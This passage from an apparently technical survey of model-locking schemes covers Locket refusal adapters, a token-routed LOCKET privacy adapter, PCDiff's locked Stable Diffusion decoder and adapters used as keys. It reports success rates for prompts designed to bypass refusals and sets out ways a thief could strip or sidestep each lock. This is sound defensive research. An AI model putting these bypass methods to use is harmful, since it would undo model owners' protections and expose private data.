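The training objective has two parts. The first keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. The second teaches the model to refuse requests for the locked feature, even when the training process perturbs its hidden activations in the way most likely to produce an answer. These perturbations are meant to prepare the adapter for prompts designed to bypass the refusal.

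When several adapters were combined, their refusals added up, and the model began to answer every prompt with a string of apologies. He and colleagues therefore limit the combined adapter's strength in each layer, measured by its spectral norm. For example, suppose two adapters have norms of 1.0 and 0.9, and the limit is 0.8 times the larger norm, or 0.8. If their sum has a norm of 1.7, the program multiplies the sum by 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47.

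They tested two DeepSeek models with 7 billion weights, one for mathematics and one for programming, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama's scores, in per cent, were:

| Task | Nothing locked | Mathematics locked | Database queries locked | Summaries locked | MMLU locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| Database queries | 88 | 92 | 0 | 93 | 89 |
| Summaries | 32 | 34 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
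| MMLU | 67 | 64 | 71 | 68 | 0 |

Locking MMLU made the model worse at mathematics because MMLU includes mathematics questions. In practice, features may overlap much more than these four do. For example, a customer who hasn't paid for mathematics might ask for a program that solves an equation.

Prompts designed to get around the refusals worked at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% for a password-locked model. The researchers count any reply without words such as "sorry" as a success for the attacker, even if it is wrong. They accept that someone with the weights could restore a locked feature by fine-tuning, but assume that customers never get the weights.

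### The other LOCKET: a key that picks an adapter

In October 2026, Shaaban and Elmahallawy published an unrelated system with the same name. Their LOCKET protects private information that a model has learned from an organisation's documents. The organisation trains one adapter on the original documents and another on copies with names and other personal details removed. A secret token at the start of the prompt determines which adapter the model uses.

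A small network, the router, reads the model's hidden values at the position of this token. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so nothing later in the prompt can affect those values. An attacker therefore can't change the router's choice with a clever request, however long. If the token is missing or wrong, the router picks the adapter without personal details.

The tests covered five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. In one of them, the researchers hid a person's name in a court document and had the model choose it from 50 candidates. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The accuracies were, in per cent:

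| Model | Right token | Wrong or no token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 7.5 |

Without the token, the models still did three to six times better than chance, perhaps because some names can be guessed from the surrounding text. A stricter test measured the share of the documents' personal details that appeared when the models wrote freely. For Llama-3.2-1B, this share fell from 6.8% to 0.2%.

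The router chose the right adapter every time and added less than 4% to the response time. Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume that attackers can only send prompts and read answers. A thief with the adapter files could skip the router and load the adapter trained on the original documents, so the owner has to control the server, as with Locket and K-OTG.

### Image generators

There are few locks for image generators. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) lists three methods under model locking and calls the group small compared with watermarking. ModelLock, which Gao and colleagues designed for models fine-tuned on private data, uses an image generator to make its key but locks networks that analyse pictures. FMLock, by Liu, Jia and Gong (2024), makes the output quality of large general-purpose models depend on a secret key. PCDiff adds a lock to Stable Diffusion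 2.1.

Stable Diffusion works in two stages. A large network starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a compressed description of a picture, guided by the user's text. A second network, the decoder, turns this description into pixels. Gai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PCDiff*, leave the first stage alone and lock the decoder:

1. They insert a key layer, which converts a 128-bit key into numbers and uses them to alter the picture's internal values.
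2. They add more layers of the same types as the decoder's own.
3. They freeze the original layers and train the new ones with the right key, so that the pictures match those of the original model.

The training error measures only how much the pictures differ from the originals when the key is right, so training does not reward the model for producing bad pictures when the key is wrong. Yan's experiments with SpanKey showed that a classifier trained this way can learn to ignore its key, and PCDiff's results suggest that something similar happens here to some extent.

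Gai and colleagues compared 500 pictures per setting with the original model's pictures. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match, and higher is better. FID compares the general look of two sets of pictures, and lower is better.

| Layers added | Measure | Right key | Wrong key | Key layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 middle, 5 upsampling | PSNR | 28.0 | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| 6 middle, 5 upsampling | FID | 8.5 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
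| 18 middle, 7 upsampling | PSNR | 28.4 | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| 18 middle, 7 upsampling | FID | 11.3 | 44.3 | 63.8 |

On a scale from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 28.0 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 10, and 24.6 to about 15, so a wrong key in the smaller version increases the error by only about half. Gai and colleagues describe the pictures as resembling the normal ones, with visible flaws and distorted colours. These flaws might deter a design studio, but the model is still quite usable. A wrong key degrades the pictures more in the larger version, but that version takes 59% longer to make a picture, compared with 10% longer for the smaller one.

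Removing the added layers would undo the lock completely, since the original ones haven't changed. Gai and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell the two apart and would have to try combinations. Their formula for the number of combinations is

(*m* + 2)(*m* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1)³,

where *m* is the number of added middle layers and *n* the number of added upsampling layers. They say that the time needed grows exponentially, but this formula grows only about as fast as *n*³. It gives 244 combinations for the smaller version and 702 for the larger. At the reported 7 to 11 seconds per batch of pictures, trying them all would take about half an hour or two hours. If the attacker had to try every pairing of the two kinds of layer, the numbers would have to be multiplied instead of added, and the search would take about 12 hours or 12 days.

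A thief may not need to search. Stable Diffusion's decoder is public, and owners who fine-tune the model often change only the first stage. In that case, the thief could replace the locked decoder with the public one.

PCDiff needs no trusted server because the key is another input, but anyone who steals the model from a customer may find the key stored with it. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) avoids this by having the owner's server issue a separate signature for every input, so a thief who breaks into the customer's computer gets the model but not the signing service. Like daily permission from the owner's server, this lets the owner end a licence but requires a connection.

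### Can an adapter be the key?

In the AdaLoc paper, Wang and colleagues say that a LoRA adapter can't serve as the key because the base model still works without it. This is true of an ordinary adapter on an intact model, but whether it matters depends on who owns the base model. A company that fine-tunes a public model loses nothing if the base model works without the adapter, since anyone can download the base model. The company wants to protect what is in the adapter, and keeping the adapter secret may be enough.

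The argument also fails if the owner locks the base first. There are two ways to do this.

The adapter itself could serve as the key. The owner would subtract a secret product *BA* from a layer's weights *W* and publish *W*′ = *W* − *BA*. Users who have *B* and *A* as their adapter would recover *W* exactly. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 would make a very small key. But a thief would have equally few numbers to find, and could search for them directly by fine-tuning a new adapter of the same rank. An adapter could also restore filters that AdaLoc has removed, but in a layer of this size it would need a rank of up to about 410, or 3.4 million numbers, which is twice as many as a list of the missing weights.

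Alternatively, the adapter could carry only the update while a separate key unlocks the base model. The owner would lock the model once by setting some weights to zero, as in AdaLoc, give users the missing weights as the key, and train every later update as an adapter on the unlocked model. Users would keep the same locked file and the same key. The adapter might not have to be secret, because the model it attaches to doesn't work without the key. AdaLoc is meant to allow updates without new keys, but it sends new key values each time, so this arrangement would come closer to that goal. However, one leaked key would open all later versions unless the owner encrypted the adapters. LoREnc comes close to this arrangement, but its users need a new correction with each adapter.

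The second option looks better for protecting a valuable base model, because the update can be larger than the key without weakening the lock. Nobody seems to have tested it with AdaLoc. Researchers would have to check that an adapter trained on the unlocked model does not partly repair the locked one.

### Updating the new designs

None of these locks requires the owner to start again after every update, but each leaves different parts of the model free to change:

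| Design | What the owner can update while keeping the lock | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLA | Any weights outside the shuffled matrix; changes to that matrix need the same secret rearrangement | No update test |
| K-OTG | The scrambling code can stay, but a new adapter has to learn the "blocked" marker again | No update test in the main results |
| Locket | New features need one new adapter each; after a change to the base, the old adapters may no longer fit | Tests with up to eight features, all on unchanged base models |
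| LOCKET with tokens | Either adapter; after a change to the base, the router may need new training | Tests with three different adapters for requests without a token |
| PCDiff | The first stage, which does most of the work | No update test |

For LLA, an adapter on another layer should work as it does on the unlocked model, because the right key makes the two models equivalent. If the adapter changes the shuffled matrix, the owner has to rotate and shuffle *B* in the same way as the stored weights. A large update might also move the outliers, so that a wrong key would harm the model's performance less. The owner could check this by running the updated model with random keys.

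Shaaban and Elmahallawy come closest to measuring the effect of an update. They replaced the adapter for requests without a token with versions that used other privacy methods, and accuracy with the right token stayed at 29.4%. It had to stay the same, because the router reads the base model before the program attaches any adapter, and the adapter for requests with the right token hadn't changed. They also say an owner can replace a leaked token by retraining only the router, which has about 5 million weights for the smallest Llama.

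He et al. report that locking eight features at once reduced performance by no more than 15%. If the owner replaces the base model with a newer version, refusal adapters trained on the old one might leave gaps in the refusals or cause the new model to refuse harmless requests.

With PCDiff, the owner can update the first stage by sending an adapter, without changing the decoder. A thief can use the same adapter with the public decoder, so the lock protects the update no better than it protects the original model.
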